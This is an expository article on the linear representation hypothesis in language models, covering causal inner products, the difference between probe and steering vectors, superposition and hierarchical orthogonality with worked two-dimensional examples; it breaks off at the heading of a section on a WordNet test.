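# Sparse autoencoders and the orthogonality of feature directions in language models

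## Feature directions, read-out directions and inner products

For each token of a text (a word or a piece of one), a large language model computes a vector at each layer, often several thousand numbers long, called the token's activation. Individual numbers in an activation seldom correspond to anything a person could name, but directions in the space of activations often do. For example, moving an activation in one direction makes the output more French, and moving it in another makes the output more likely to concern a woman. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Much of interpretability research, the attempt to explain models from their internals, rests on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

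Researchers look for these directions in two ways. One is to start with named concepts and seek a way of measuring angles that puts independent concepts at right angles. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a large learned set. This method needs no list of concepts and doesn't constrain the angles between directions. Comparing the two methods takes some linear algebra, most of which can be shown with a two-dimensional example.

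### From an activation to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each token starts as an embedding vector and how every later block reads the current vector and adds its output to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation, written h from here on, is its value for one token after one layer.

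At the end the model has to turn h into a prediction. It stores one unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and the dot product h · γ(y) is that token's score, or logit. The softmax then raises e to each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

P(y | h) = exp(h · γ(y)) / Σ exp(h · γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

Take an invented model with two dimensions and four tokens, and suppose that the text so far gives h = (1, −2).

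| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.53 |
| roi | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.07 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.20 |

The four words come from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024), where they illustrate two causally separable concepts. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Here, each combination of male or female with English or French has its own word. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

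### Four meanings of "linear"

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation", all of which the example can illustrate. The oldest is a difference vector shared by several word pairs. Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives (1, 0), and so does subtracting "roi" from "reine", so (1, 0) stands for male-to-female. Real models satisfy this only approximately at best. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of one set of analogy puzzles and under 30% of a larger one.

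Another meaning is that a linear probe can measure the concept. A probe is a vector w whose dot product with the activation gives a score for the concept. In the example, h · (1, 0) = 1, which is the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and also of "reine" against "roi". Park and colleagues prove more generally that where the difference vector exists, its dot product with the activation gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that may vary from pair to pair. But a probe fitted to data need not match that vector. If the French texts in the data were mostly about men, the probe's score could depend partly on whether a text is French as well as on maleness.

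The last of their three is intervention: adding a steering vector to h changes the concept and leaves the others alone.

Work on sparse autoencoders starts from a fourth, additive sense, which goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Here the activation is a sum of feature vectors, h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …, where the coefficient xᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes this a formal postulate and adds the conditions that there are many more features than dimensions and that at most K features have a nonzero coefficient on any one text. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two players, England and a decisive win, and nearly every other feature has a coefficient of zero.

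In the additive sense, a feature can span more than one dimension. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argue that what matters is whether features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and that a feature spread over a plane could do both. Lee and colleagues list models that represent the days of the week on a circle. These examples count against the claim that every feature is one direction, but they are consistent with features being additive.

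### Vectors that add and vectors that read

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept are both lists of d numbers, but they are not always interchangeable. In the example, suppose the aim is to make the output more female. Adding the read-out vector for that concept, (1, 0), to h gives (2, −2). This raises the probability of a female word from 0.73 to 0.88, but it also raises the probability of a French word from 0.27 to 0.50. Adding (1, −1) instead produces the same 0.88 and leaves French at 0.27, because (1, −1) has zero dot product with (1, 1), the read-out vector for French.

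Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the first procedure a "type mismatch" and observed the same leak in a real model. They steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe eventually made "maintains" more probable than "maintain", but along the way it shifted a good deal of probability onto the word "to". They avoid the leak by instead adding the probe to the average unembedding vector under the model's current predictions, and then finding the activation that produces the shifted average.

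A change of coordinates brings out the difference. Let an invertible matrix A replace every activation h by Ah. A vector v that somebody adds to h has to become Av, because A(h + v) = Ah + Av. A read-out vector w has to become some w′ that gives the same score as before, so that w′ · Ah = w · h for every h. Moving A to the other side of the dot product gives Aᵀw′ = w, hence

v → Av, w → A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. Unembedding vectors are read-outs too. A model with activations Ah and unembedding vectors A⁻ᵀγ(y) therefore assigns exactly the same probabilities to every token, and Park, Choe and Veitch conclude that training, which sees only those probabilities, cannot prefer one set of coordinates to the other.

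In the example, let A have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and the read-out vector (1, 0) stays (1, 0). The two vectors had different components in the old coordinates and have the same components in the new ones, though the model's behaviour is unchanged. Whether a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

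Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts read-out vectors into added vectors consistently under every coordinate change A is the one that sends them all to zero. The proof uses the coordinate changes that leave a given read-out vector w fixed. A consistent rule must convert w into a vector that these changes also leave fixed, and the only vector they all leave fixed is zero.

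In an actual network, A can be chosen freely for the vector that goes straight into the softmax, but less freely earlier in the residual stream. There, a normalisation step before each block divides the activation by a size computed in the model's own coordinates. An arbitrary A would disrupt this step, while a rotation need not. One could also object that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who draws a general conclusion from such angles to show that they persist across training runs. That seems a fair requirement, and they note that researchers rarely meet it.

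There is also direct evidence that the two kinds of vector differ in practice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared two standard ways of getting a direction from labelled examples. The mean difference Δμ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, so it transforms like v. The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ corrects for Σ, the spread of activations within each class. Since Σ becomes AΣAᵀ under a change of coordinates, the discriminant becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ, which is how read-outs transform. They built a continuous family of directions between a regularised discriminant and the mean difference, and tested it on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant.

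The best probe was never the best steering direction. Directions near the discriminant end scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, while for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also used fitted linear maps to transfer directions between models, applying the forward map to steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map to probes, following the same pair of laws. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, though some of that loss may come from the maps.

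### Inner products

Length, angle and orthogonality all depend on an inner product. Choose a symmetric matrix M that is positive definite, meaning that xᵀMx is greater than zero for every nonzero vector x. Then

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy

is an inner product. The length of x is the square root of ⟨x, x⟩, the cosine of the angle between x and y is ⟨x, y⟩ divided by both lengths, and x and y are orthogonal when ⟨x, y⟩ = 0. With M equal to the identity matrix, this is the ordinary dot product, the Euclidean inner product.

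In the example, the read-out vectors are (1, 0) for male-to-female and (1, 1) for English-to-French. Their dot product is 1, and they are 45 degrees apart. They are orthogonal under the inner product given by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), because M times (1, 1) is (0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, but their inner product under M is −1.

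This M equals A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, with A from above, so xᵀMy is the ordinary dot product of A⁻ᵀx and A⁻ᵀy, the same two read-out vectors in the new coordinates. Choosing an inner product therefore amounts to choosing coordinates and using the ordinary dot product in them. For any two vectors that do not lie on one line, some M makes them orthogonal, namely the one for coordinates in which they are the axes. A report that two concept directions are orthogonal is therefore informative only if M was determined by something other than those two directions. Yao and colleagues point out that none of the senses of "linear" requires an inner product, but much of the usual evidence in the literature, especially cosines, does.

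An inner product also converts between read-out vectors and steering vectors. Multiplying the read-out vector (1, 0) by M gives (1, −1), the steering vector that left French unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch use this conversion systematically with their causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions.

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, whichever M defines the inner product. A model with a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which causes some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features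 were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with an activation of 1 has a dot product of 0.31 with each neighbour's direction. Errors of that size are tolerable when features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear step can filter some of them out. The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more features.

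A model could keep interference low without storing features in nearly orthogonal directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give an example in which the added vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but both features can still be read perfectly because each feature's read-out vector is orthogonal to the other's added vector. Interference depends on the inner products between one feature's read-out vector and the added vectors of other features. Garg and colleagues trace some of the confusion about sparse autoencoders to the distinction between these two kinds of vector, since an autoencoder has a detecting vector and an added vector for every feature, and people have asked which is the true one.

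The same condition gives a usable definition of "disentangled", which is often used to mean "orthogonal". *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proposed that a representation is disentangled when it splits into separate parts and each kind of change in the world affects only its own part. The definition does not prescribe a basis. In the example from *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022), a change in an object's size affects the "size subspace" but not the position subspace. For directions in a language model, this means that wᵢ · vⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are different concepts, so adding one concept does not change the read-out of another. In the four-word model, (1, −1) changes only the sex and (0, 1) changes only the language, so the two are disentangled even though the angle between them is 135 degrees under the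 ordinary dot product. In superposition the condition can hold only approximately, because in d dimensions at most d pairs of feature and read-out directions can satisfy it exactly.

Sparse autoencoders and the causal inner product are both meant to yield features that are disentangled in this sense, but they impose different conditions. Sparsity allows only a few of the coefficients xᵢ to be nonzero on any one text, while orthogonality restricts the vectors and applies only after an M is chosen. This leaves the question of whether sparsely active features are also orthogonal.

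## The inner product that makes independent concepts orthogonal

Training does not determine a model's coordinates, so we need another principle to choose an inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch choose one based on meaning, requiring concepts that can vary independently to have orthogonal directions. They estimate this inner product from the model's vocabulary, without a list of concepts. Their construction applies to the last step of the model, which takes the dot product of the final activation h with each unembedding vector γ(y).

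### Concepts as pairs of words

In this framework, a concept W is a variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values, 0 and 1, ordered so that male-to-female and female-to-male have opposite signs. They specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in W, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Y(0) and Y(1) are the two words of a pair, and Y(w, z) is the word with value w of W and value z of another concept Z. W and Z are causally separable if all four words Y(w, z) exist, regardless of how often the concepts occur together in text.

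A concept can have a direction on each side of the dot product h · γ(y). The unembedding direction γ_W is a read-out vector that comes from words. It exists if γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ_W for every counterfactual pair. The embedding direction λ_W is a steering vector that comes from contexts. "Embedding" here means the final activation of a whole context, unlike the token embedding at the model's input. For example, changing "He is the monarch of England, " to "She is the monarch of England, " has to make a female word more likely and, given the sex of the word, leave the odds of every separable concept unchanged. If the differences h₁ − h₀ between all such pairs of contexts are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is λ_W.

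### Measuring and intervening

The measurement theorem is the log-odds result for difference vectors. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities the denominators cancel, which leaves

log [P(Y(1) | h) / P(Y(0) | h)] = h · (γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α h · γ_W,

where α is positive and depends on the pair.

A lemma connects the two directions. For every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0.

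The proof compares two contexts that fit the definition of λ_W. The odds between the two words of a Z pair are the same in both, so by the measurement theorem (h₁ − h₀) · γ_Z = 0. The odds of W go up, so (h₁ − h₀) · γ_W > 0. Since h₁ − h₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W, the lemma follows. Conversely, if W has d − 1 separable concepts whose directions form a basis together with γ_W, the two conditions determine λ_W except for its length.

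The intervention theorem follows because adding cλ_W to h changes the log-odds of a Z pair by αc λ_W · γ_Z, which is zero, and those of a W pair by αc λ_W · γ_W, which grows with c. Steering towards "female" therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "roi" against "king".

This guarantee covers only the odds within a pair. Suppose the four-word model had a fifth word, marked for neither sex nor language, whose unembedding vector (1, 0.5) lies at the center of the other four. At h = (1, −2) its probability is 0.16. Adding the steering vector (1, −1) once lowers that to 0.13, and adding it three times lowers it to 0.06, although the odds of "roi" against "king" stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier work, raise this objection to it and judge steering by probabilities instead.

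### The causal inner product

Training doesn't fix the coordinates or the origin of the unembedding vectors. The origin is arbitrary because adding the same vector to every γ shifts all the scores equally. The ordinary dot product of γ_W and γ_Z changes with the coordinates, so we can't learn anything about the concepts from its value alone.

Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product as any inner product ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy for which ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable. Their unification theorem states that such an M turns read-out directions into steering directions:

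Mγ_W = λ_W, up to a positive factor.

The proof uses the lemma's converse. Mγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W, equal to the squared length of γ_W under M, and a zero dot product with each γ_Z by the definition of M. Only λ_W satisfies both conditions. This is very useful in practice because word pairs are then enough to build a steering vector, and they are easier to find than pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept.

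In the four-word model, the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) is a causal inner product. The directions γ_W = (1, 0) for male-to-female and γ_Z = (1, 1) for English-to-French have a Euclidean cosine of 0.71 but are orthogonal under M. Mγ_W = (1, −1) is the steering vector that leaves the language unchanged.

One can also absorb M into the coordinates by multiplying every γ by M^½ and every h by M^−½, which makes γ_W and λ_W the same vector. Later theoretical work often starts from this unified space. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses it to describe a concept such as "bird" as the region where projections onto several attribute directions all exceed a threshold.

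The theorems assume that a causal inner product exists. But at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in a d-dimensional space, so a model with more than d mutually separable concepts, each with its own direction, cannot have an exact causal inner product. If superposition is as widespread as Elhage and colleagues propose, orthogonality can be at best approximate.

### Estimating it from the vocabulary

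In principle, one could find the directions of many concepts and solve for the M that makes the separable ones orthogonal. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this would take thousands of well-estimated concepts, so Park and colleagues instead consider tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, regardless of how common each token is. They assume that if W and Z are causally separable, a random token's value of W gives no information about its value of Z. For instance, knowing that a random word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ are independent for a random γ, though the proof only needs them to be uncorrelated.

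With λ_W = Mγ_W and λ_Z = Mγ_Z, zero correlation means

γ_Wᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ_Z = 0,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. If M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the left side shrinks to γ_Wᵀ M γ_Z, and this is the orthogonality that the definition asks for. The resulting estimate is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y.

Using it amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

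This inner product is one of a family. Let the columns of G be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length one under M. The theorem is that M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D, where D is some diagonal matrix with positive entries. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on M, but a symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The d diagonal entries of D account for the difference. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity. With this choice, M can be computed without knowing G.

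The choice of D does not affect whether separable concepts are orthogonal, but it does affect other angles. In the example, any M with rows (a, −a) and (−a, c), where c > a > 0, makes γ_W and γ_Z orthogonal. The step from "king" to "reine", (2, 1), combines both concepts. Its cosine with γ_W is 0.71 when a = 1 and c = 2, and 0.32 when a = 1 and c = 10. The measured similarity of two dependent concepts therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

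The estimator can be checked on the four words. Their unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have a covariance matrix with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), which is four times the M used above. The vocabulary alone gives the right inner product, without information about which differences stand for sex and which for language, because the vocabulary is balanced. Adding a second word with the vector of "queen" and another with the vector of "roi" makes sex and language correlated across the vocabulary, and the estimated cosine between γ_W and γ_Z becomes 0.33 instead of zero.

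Unlike the ordinary dot product, this estimate of the inner product gives the same angles in all coordinates. Under the change of coordinates γ → A⁻ᵀγ, the matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹ becomes A Cov(γ)⁻¹ Aᵀ, so the factors of A cancel in ⟨x, y⟩. The vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W also transforms as a steering vector should. Yao and colleagues proved that no nonzero rule converts read-outs into added vectors consistently, but their theorem covers only rules that use the vector alone, whereas multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ uses the whole vocabulary.

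### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the construction on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, most of them from a standard collection of word analogies. Ten concern verb forms, such as "accept" to "accepts", and four are pairs of languages. Others include country to capital, lower to upper case, and frequent to infrequent. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

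They first tested whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction. They averaged the differences for all pairs but one, projected the remaining pair's difference onto the average, and compared the result with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction far better than random pairs did for every concept except thing-to-part ("bus" to "seats"), which appears to have no linear representation.

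They then computed the estimated inner product between every two concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most values were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks of related concepts along the diagonal, one for the verb forms and one for the languages. Some of the isolated larger values also have a plausible explanation. The lower-to-upper-case direction overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

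A scatter plot in an appendix compares λ_W · γ with λ_Z · γ across the whole vocabulary. The two are uncorrelated for male-to-female and English-to-French and correlated for two verb forms. The plot repeats the heatmap, so it isn't a separate test of the independence assumption. With λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the covariance of λ_W · γ and λ_Z · γ is exactly γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z, which the heatmap already shows.

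The French-to-Spanish probe is better evidence because it tests the direction on activations that were not used to estimate it. Park and colleagues took a little over 200 Wikipedia passages in each language and computed h · γ_W for each passage. Most French passages scored negative and most Spanish passages scored positive, as the measurement theorem predicts. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages.

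For steering, they had ChatGPT-4 write contexts that "king" should complete, kept 15, and added αCov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the final activation with α rising from 0 to 0.4. The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". The lower-to-upper-case vector raised the log-odds of "King" but barely changed those of "queen", and French-to-Spanish changed neither by much. Logits are linear in the final activation, so a given α shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount in every context, and the plots test less than the 15 contexts suggest. The plots show whether these particular words fit directions averaged over many pairs.

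The most likely words after the intervention depend on context. After "Long live the", "queen" rose to first place and "king" dropped out of the top five by α = 0.4. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at α = 0.4 was "woman", and "queen", the counterfactual partner of "king", was second. The intervention moved the output towards the concept in both cases.

### Why the ordinary dot product sometimes works

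Park and colleagues were surprised to find, in a comparison in the appendix, that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. The frequent-to-infrequent direction had large Euclidean products with many separable concepts, and these were smaller under the causal inner product. English-to-French had small Euclidean products with the other language pairs, but large causal inner products with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, with which it shares a language.

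In Gemma-2B, by contrast, the Euclidean heatmap had no sensible structure, while the causal one looked much as it had in LLaMA-2. Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so the position of the origin may matter in this model. The comparison is the strongest argument in the paper for choosing the inner product carefully, because the LLaMA-2 results alone could suggest that the choice hardly matters.

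Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why the Euclidean inner product partly works. The training loss does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the result of gradient descent does, because it starts from particular vectors and moves them in particular steps. They study a simplified model in which every token is a list of binary concepts and every context fixes some of them. For one part of the prediction task, they prove that gradient descent from mutually orthogonal starting vectors of equal length makes the differences for a given concept parallel. It also aligns the word differences with the context differences, so that γ_W and λ_W point the same way. Unrelated concepts are then orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, because λ_W · γ_Z = 0 implies γ_W · γ_Z = 0.

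In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of difference was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues took translated sentences from a collection of books and compared the average difference between two languages with the word directions of 27 concepts. Matching language pairs had higher cosines than unrelated concepts, but well below those in the simulations. So γ_W and λ_W partly align in a real model, which is consistent with the dot product being partly causal. Correcting by Cov(γ)⁻¹ matters most where the unembedding vectors spread unevenly. If they spread equally in all directions, Cov(γ) would be a multiple of the identity and the two inner products would agree up to scale.

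### A replication across languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the same estimator to three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They studied all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, and three concepts unrelated to language choice. Most language pairs had a stable direction, although it was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly near-orthogonal, and the exceptions followed known similarities between languages. Directions involving German again overlapped with capitalisation.

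Near-orthogonality by itself is weak evidence. Marinov and colleagues caution that it can arise in any high-dimensional space after whitening, so they concentrate on the exceptions. This worry is central to the later dispute over concept hierarchies. The language pairs English-to-Dutch and French-to-Spanish are also nearly orthogonal, although they are not causally separable by the original definition, since no word can be both English and French. Geometry explains why. If four languages are equally far from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, edges that share no corner are perpendicular and edges that share one meet at 60 degrees. LLaMA-2's language pairs have this pattern too, so two orthogonal directions need not belong to independent concepts.

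Steering worked less well than the geometry might suggest. Adding the estimated vectors shifted log-odds in the expected direction, but Marinov and colleagues found that control over the generated text was limited and depended heavily on context and on how words split into tokens.

### Single words and a single covariance

The method can only find a concept's direction using words that are one token each. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the pair "prince" and "princess" cannot be used. Park and colleagues could drop such pairs, but they had no way to correct for tokens that appear in several words. For example, the French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so its unembedding vector reflects more than its French meaning. The definition also excludes concepts that no single word expresses, such as whether an argument is sound.

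A different weakness is that Cov(γ) gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight in every context. After "Long live the", almost all of those tokens are irrelevant. Park, Nief and colleagues replace it with Cov(γ | h), the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. To take a small step along a probe β, they solve

Cov(γ | h) Δh = εβ

for the change Δh, then recompute the covariance at the new activation and repeat. Each step has the form of the earlier steering vector, an inverse covariance times a read-out. The two agree exactly at h = 0, where every token is equally likely.

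However, the inner product now varies with the context and sometimes does not exist. When nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains almost no variation between male and female words, and the equation may have no solution. Adding a small multiple of the identity to the matrix keeps it invertible. On Gemma-3-4B and on an image-text model, this method disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe directly did. The difference was often small when the probe was a mean difference of activations, which is already the kind of vector one adds to activations.

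The fixed version is still useful for studying the vocabulary itself. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found coherent features only after the vectors were whitened this way.

### Earlier layers

Both versions cover only the final activation. An activation at an earlier layer affects the softmax only through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear and draw on earlier tokens. A small change v in the activation changes the logits by roughly Jv, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. J is the list of unembedding vectors at the last step, but it varies with context at earlier layers.

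One response is to average over contexts. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use the average of JᵀJ as an inner product on a layer's activations. They attribute this definition to Park and colleagues, who actually use Cov(γ)⁻¹ on unembedding vectors. The two are related because, at the last step, JᵀJ is the sum of γγᵀ over the vocabulary. Apart from scale and centring, this sum is Cov(γ), which is the matching inner product for steering vectors. The proof that separable concepts are orthogonal does not carry over, however, and Sarkar and Deka did not test whether such concepts are orthogonal under their inner product. They instead estimated how many directions affect the output at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found about 1,990 out of 2,304. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130.

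Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, keep the inner product dependent on context. They use the matrix JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. At the last step this matrix equals Cov(γ | h), so it extends the context-dependent inner product to earlier layers. They computed it for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a single context, the output was sensitive to a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions.

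The few directions that matter also change with the context. For each concept and context, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that best promotes the concept's words, again a regularised inverse times a read-out. In early layers, the directions for one concept in two contexts were nearly orthogonal, and in most models their cosine stayed below 0.2 in later layers. These Euclidean cosines depend on the choice of coordinates, so a second test compared the directions' effects on the output instead. A direction calculated for another context had less than 10% of the local direction's alignment with the concept in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

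Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, found the same dependence for single tokens. At the middle layers, no fixed read-out direction for a token can have an average cosine above 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B, or 0.35 in OLMo3-7B, with the directions that the model uses in different contexts. They also compared read-out directions with writing directions. At the output, the writing direction is the unembedding vector multiplied by the inverse of the sum of γγᵀ, which is the causal steering formula without centring. They carry it back to earlier layers through the Jacobian. A small move along the writing direction raised the intended token's logit more than any other token's in 98% of cases in SmolLM3 and 100% in OLMo3, compared with 56% and 79% for the read-out direction. When they pushed the second most likely token into first place, the writing direction disturbed the other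 tokens about half as much as the read-out direction in SmolLM3, and a third as much in OLMo3.

The conversion from reading to writing therefore still works at earlier layers if it is recomputed for each context. Using a single matrix per layer loses much of the benefit, though it may keep some. Shafran and Geva averaged their matrix over the examples of a concept and restricted a linear probe to the matrix's 128 most influential directions. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118% across the four models, while median classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. None of these experiments tested whether causally separable concepts are orthogonal at an inner layer, where most sparse autoencoders are trained.

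## Orthogonality in concept hierarchies and the dispute over what it shows

The causal inner product was built for contrasts that pairs of words can express, such as male and female. Many concepts, such as "animal", have no such pairs, because words for animals have no non-animal counterparts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the framework to these concepts and derive a prediction about nested ones. For example, the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They found this pattern in two models. Critics answered that the same procedure would produce it from almost any vectors, including random ones.

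### From directions to vectors

Park and colleagues work in the whitened coordinates, where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. Each token y has the vector

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−½) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector.

Here, a feature is a yes-or-no property, such as being an animal, together with the set of tokens that have it. A concept is subordinate to a feature if all the concept's tokens are in that set. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal", and so is the contrast between mammal and bird.

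For hierarchies, Park and colleagues require a steering vector to leave subordinate concepts unchanged, as well as causally separable ones. Mammal-to-bird is not causally separable from "animal", because every bird is an animal. Without the requirement about subordinate concepts, an "animal" vector could therefore make dogs more likely relative to eagles.

This addition has a strong consequence. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of "eagle" against "dog" by ℓ · (g(eagle) − g(dog)), which now has to be zero. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with ℓ, and by the same argument so must every non-animal word. The origin of the unembedding vectors is arbitrary, so one can choose it to make the non-animal value zero:

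ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise, with b > 0.

A cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy this equality only approximately, with a scatter that is small compared with b.

The constant b also gives the direction ℓ a length. ℓ is scaled so that ℓ · ℓ = b, which puts its tip at the point onto which all the animal words project. In an invented model with three words, "dog" is at (1, 1), "eagle" at (1, −1) and "stone" at (0, 0). The animal vector is (1, 0), because its dot products with the three words are 1, 1 and 0 and its squared length is 1. The mammal vector is (1, 1), with dot products 2, 0 and 0 and squared length 2.

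Once vectors have lengths, subtracting them is meaningful, so the contrast from mammal to bird is the bird vector minus the mammal vector. A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors of those values.

### The theorem

Hierarchical orthogonality is the statement that, for any feature w and any feature z subordinate to it,

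ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

To see why, let w be "animal" and z be "mammal". The difference ℓ_z − ℓ_w has one constant dot product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and zero with everything else, so it represents the contrast between other animals and mammals. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding ℓ_w must not change it, which in these coordinates means that ℓ_w and ℓ_z − ℓ_w are orthogonal. In the three-word model, the difference is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to ℓ_w = (1, 0).

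Park and colleagues prove three variants. The contrast between mammal and bird is orthogonal both to the animal vector and to the contrast between plant and animal. Along a chain such as organism, animal, mammal, each step is orthogonal to the next.

The theorem can be rearranged as ℓ_w · ℓ_z = ℓ_w · ℓ_w, where ℓ_w is the vector for the parent concept, such as "animal", and ℓ_z is the vector for its child, such as "mammal". The cosine between them is therefore the parent's length divided by the child's, which is 0.71 in the three-word model, so the theorem doesn't make the two vectors orthogonal. If the mammal vector is close to the average of the mammal words, the equation means that mammals project onto the animal vector as far as the average animal does.

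### The WordNet test

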